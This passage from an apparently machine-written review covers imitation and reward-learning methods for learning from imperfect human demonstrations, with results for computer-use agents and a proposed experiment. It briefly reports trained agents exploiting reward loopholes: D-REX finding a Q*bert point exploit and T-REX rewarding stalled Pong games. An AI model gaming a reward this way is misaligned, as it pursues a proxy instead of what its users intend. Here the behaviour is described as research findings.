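| AMEX | 56.2 | 69.3 |

Browsing and searching are both correct ways to open an app, so the choice between them can help show whether agents copy a style. An agent that has picked up the habit of browsing will browse on a test where the annotators searched, and it will lose points even though it opens the right app.

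The difference in style could explain much of the gap. Android in the Wild tasks average 6.5 steps, so each step where the two routes differ accounts for about 15 points, and two such steps would more than cover the 20-point gap. AMEX tasks average 12.8 steps, so it would take about three to cover the 24-point gap there.

But the results for individual apps suggest that other differences matter too. The gap was less than 2 points for one app and 35 points for the shopping app SHEIN. AMEX tasks typically begin by opening an app, so a difference in how people open apps should reduce the score by a similar amount for each one. Chai and colleagues also point out that AMEX has newer versions of apps, with different icons, colours and buttons. Its tasks are longer, and most Android in the Wild tasks take place in Chrome and other apps built into the phone.

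The transfer result is therefore weak evidence that agents copy style. To isolate style, researchers could have two groups do the same tasks in the same app versions, telling one group to search and the other to browse.

### Learning from better and worse attempts

If agents do copy shared habits, a method that infers a reward might do better. A demonstrator who never performs a task well can still reveal what she wants if someone says which of her attempts went better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used this idea in a method called T-REX. It takes recordings ranked from worst to best and trains a neural network to score each screen, so that better recordings get higher totals. If two recordings have totals R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that the second is better is

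exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Boltzmann formula applied to whole recordings instead of single actions. Reinforcement learning then trains an agent to maximise the score. Because the method assumes only that some recordings are better than others, the agent can in principle outperform all of them.

In tests on eight Atari games, T-REX learned from demonstrations by partly trained AI players. It beat the best demonstration in seven games and scored more than twice as high in four of them. In the driving game Enduro it scored 587, against 84 for the best demonstration. It scored 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. These figures come from the best of three training runs, which favours the method. When T-REX learned from recordings of human novices, ranked by their true scores, it beat the best novice in three of five games.

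The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. Online workers who ranked pairs of the AI players' playthroughs were right about 63 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

T-REX learns by comparing ranked recordings, so it can learn to drop a habit only if some recordings lack it and rank higher. For example, if a few of the office worker's colleagues use the built-in report instead of exporting data, and the person ranking the recordings prefers theirs, T-REX can learn that exporting wastes time.

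The method can also reward a by-product of good performance instead of the goal. In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favored long games with no clear winner, presumably because better players lasted longer.

T-REX also worked in simulated robot tasks when the researchers ranked recordings by date, assuming that the demonstrator was improving. That would be a bad assumption for the office worker, who used the report until it crashed and has exported ever since. Ranking her recordings by date would place exporting above using the report.

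### Ranking behaviour by adding noise

People often don't have time to rank recordings. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, therefore generate the rankings automatically. Their method, D-REX, works as follows:

1. Clone the demonstrator's behaviour.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At noise level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise acts normally.
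3. Rank runs with less noise above runs with more.
4. Infer a reward from these rankings with T-REX, and train an agent on it.

D-REX assumes that random actions make the clone worse, which the researchers confirmed in two simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. It then beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine, again using the best of three runs and partly trained AI demonstrators. In the shooting game Beam Rider, it scored 7,220, against 2,216 for the best demonstration. In Q*bert, it found a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. It therefore beat the demonstrator by the game's own score, but an agent trained on an inferred reward may exploit loopholes in other tasks too.

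D-REX should handle misclicks well. A clone that misclicks on 5 per cent of steps will press more wrong buttons as noise increases, so the learned reward will penalise pressing them.

Habits also satisfy the method's assumption, but the reward it learns from them is wrong. Suppose the clone always exports, and the export takes ten steps. With 10 per cent noise, it completes all ten without a random action only 35 per cent of the time, and with 50 per cent noise it almost never does. Finished spreadsheets therefore appear mostly in the high-ranked runs, and the learned reward will tend to favour them. Likewise, if the clone usually charges sales, which is the wrong cost centre, completed charges to sales will be more common when there is less noise.

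Brown, Goo and Niekum also prove a condition that guarantees an agent will beat its demonstrator:

J(π\*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ)

The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best possible policy. On the right, ε_Φ measures how much the trained agent's behavior differs from that policy's, and ‖ε‖ is the largest error in the inferred reward for any state. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the condition multiplies ‖ε‖ by 200.

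Bad demonstrators are therefore easier to beat than good ones. If the office worker's export loses her only 1 point, the guarantee holds only if the reward is accurate to within 0.005 in every state, even if training is otherwise perfect. If a learner gives any substantial reward for finished spreadsheets, its error would be far above that limit.

### Estimating how skilled each person is

Another approach is to work out whose actions to trust. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, describe a method called ILEED that does this without being told who is skilled. For a choice among a fixed list of actions, it models person i as

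πᵢ(a | s) = ρ · π\*(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / |A|

Here π\* is the skilled policy to be recovered, |A| is the number of possible actions, and ρ is the person's skill on screen s, from 0 to 1. This resembles the earlier mixture for slips, except that the slip rate varies by person and screen, and a slip is equally likely to produce any action. ILEED estimates π\* and everyone's skill together by finding the values that best explain the recordings.

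ILEED, a method from Beliaev and colleagues, did better than competing methods in 21 of 23 tests, with an average improvement of 7 per cent. The tests included human chess endgames and robomimic, a 2021 collection of robot demonstrations by people with different levels of skill. ILEED did about as well on mixed data as a method trained only on the high-quality demonstrations, which is good evidence that a learner can discount weak demonstrators. But a less skilled person may make more slips, take longer routes and misunderstand the task, and the comparison doesn't show which of these ILEED discounted.

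A regular habit doesn't fit ILEED's assumption that unskilled people act at random. Suppose a screen offers 100 actions, and one colleague always uses the report while another always exports. If the model treated the second colleague as unskilled, it would give each export a probability of 1 per cent, and ten exports in a row a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The model fits far better if exporting is part of the skilled policy. If everyone behaves identically, ILEED has no advantage over ordinary behaviour cloning.

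*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) extends the approach to inferring rewards. Its method, IRLEED, models differences in people's accuracy as well as their precision. This comes closer to modelling habitual errors, since an inaccurate person can be consistently off target. In one comparison, IRLEED improved on standard IRL by 30.3 per cent on average. It should help most when people are inaccurate in different ways, because an inaccuracy they all share looks like part of the goal.

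In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that errors are random. Their method, LEOS-IL, treats every demonstrator as mixing the same good policy with the same bad one, but in different proportions. They train a classifier to predict which demonstrator took each recorded action. If one person mostly behaves well and another mostly badly, the actions that distinguish them also help to separate good behaviour from bad.

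The classifier can separate the two groups but can't identify which is the good one. This is a small version of the problem with the rational and perverse workers, and solving it also requires information from outside the recordings. An expert checks the labels on five actions, and the system swaps the two groups' labels if most of those checked are wrong. In a further test, checking one action worked about as well.

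Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on simulated robots, taking the good actions from a fully trained agent and the bad ones from an early stage of its training. With six demonstrators whose share of good actions ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, LEOS-IL scored 6,085 on a walking task, against 1,428 for ILEED and 1,342 for cloning. ILEED beat cloning on two of four tasks and lost on the other two, so estimating skill hardly helped when the model of errors was wrong. Unlike ILEED and cloning, LEOS-IL also practised in the simulation, which gave it an advantage.

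However, the method needs demonstrators who differ in how often they behave well. When all six behaved well only 5 to 15 per cent of the time, only 43 to 79 per cent of the actions it first labelled as good were actually good. Practice in the simulation later raised that share to at least 88 per cent.

| Method | Assumption | Does it handle a habit? |
|---|---|---|
| T-REX | Someone can rank the recordings | Only if some recordings lack the habit and rank higher |
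| D-REX | Random actions make behaviour worse | No, it tends to reward the habit |
| ILEED | Less skilled people act more randomly | No, because a habit is regular |
| IRLEED | People differ in precision and accuracy | Perhaps, if their habits differ |
| LEOS-IL | People mix the same good and bad behaviour in different proportions | Yes, if some people have the habit more than others and an expert recognises it as bad |

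The last column is mostly reasoning from each method's assumptions, because none of these experiments used office habits.

### Better and worse data for computer-use agents

For computer use, the clearest comparison of data quality concerns wrong labels rather than human errors. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) used two systems to infer what people did between one frame and the next in 53,125 instructional YouTube videos. On a separate test, one system identified 72.3 per cent of actions correctly and the other 91.7 per cent. The researchers then trained the same agents on each set of labels. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed.

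| Agent and test | No added training | Less accurate labels | More accurate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld | 27.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, WindowsAgentArena | 18.1 | 12.9 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, OSWorld | 1.9 | 5.4 | 13.0 |

The less accurate labels helped the weak agent but made the stronger one worse. The errors may have been too consistent for correct labels to outvote, because a model produced the labels and models tend to repeat their errors on similar screens. That model was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, one of the two agents being trained, so it was partly learning from its own mistakes.

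Cleaner recordings don't necessarily produce a much better agent. For *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, He, Jin and Liu (2025) collected 312 human recordings and filtered out visible errors. Annotators could also discard a recording or rewrite its task description to match what they had done. Training on these recordings raised a 72-billion-parameter model's success rate on 141 Windows tasks from 14.9 to only 17.2 per cent.

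The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet propose nine more actions for every recorded screen. Training on all ten raised success to 36.0 per cent, slightly above Claude's own 32.6. Training on a similar number of complete attempts by Claude reached only 26.2 per cent. So the human recordings helped by leading the model to relevant screens, even though nine of the ten actions it learned on each screen came from Claude. Nobody measured whether the agent dropped any of the people's habits, and some of the gain must come from having ten times as many examples and from Claude's reasoning.

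An experiment by Bu and colleagues comes closest to varying human errors directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 steps from AgentNet that contained no reflection on mistakes, and it completed 15.3 per cent of OSWorld tasks. When they replaced a tenth of the data with steps in which the reasoning responds to a human error, the model completed 16.1 per cent. With responses to agents' errors instead, it completed 18.8 per cent. The amount of data stayed the same, so the experiment is better controlled than Wang and colleagues' comparison of reasoning styles. But it tests whether agents benefit from seeing corrections, not whether they copy the errors.

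In a related test using only data from agents, success peaked at 21.4 per cent when a tenth of the steps involved reflection, and fell to 14.8 per cent when three tenths did.

None of these experiments separates slips, habits and goal errors. Each changes the overall quality of the data, the accuracy of the labels or the number of alternatives, then measures task completion.

### An experiment that would separate the three errors

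Researchers could separate them by controlling why each error happens. They could build an expense program like the office worker's and recruit people who have never used it. They could produce a habit by making the built-in report crash for some participants during the first few sessions and then repairing it, much as Gray and Veksler added and removed an obstacle. Giving some participants an email that is easy to misread could produce goal errors. Slips would occur naturally, and small menu items would make them more frequent. Asking participants about odd steps soon afterwards would confirm the causes.

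Researchers could assemble these recordings into training sets that each contain only one kind of error, plus a set with none. They should vary how common the error is. If the share of recordings with an export rises from 30 to 70 per cent, an agent trained to convergence on the match reward should switch from almost never exporting to almost always, while a cloned agent should export about as often as the people in the recordings did. An agent trained to produce correct totals in as few steps as possible should use the report in both cases. Comparing slips scattered over many screens with the same number concentrated on one would also help.

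Trained agents need tests in which copying what people did and doing what they meant require different actions. To test for the habit, researchers could ask once for the totals and once for an editable spreadsheet. An agent that exports both times has probably copied the habit, and one that uses the report both times has learned to prefer the shorter route without learning what the user wants. To test for the goal error, they could ask the agent to charge some trips to training and others to sales, and count how often it confuses the two. To test for slips, they could count clicks on the item next to the right one.

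With 400 attempts per test, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, compared with 9 for a test the size of AndroidWorld. The recordings would be fairly quick to make. At about three minutes each, the time He and colleagues needed for theirs, 1,000 would take around 50 hours, plus the sessions in which people form the habit.
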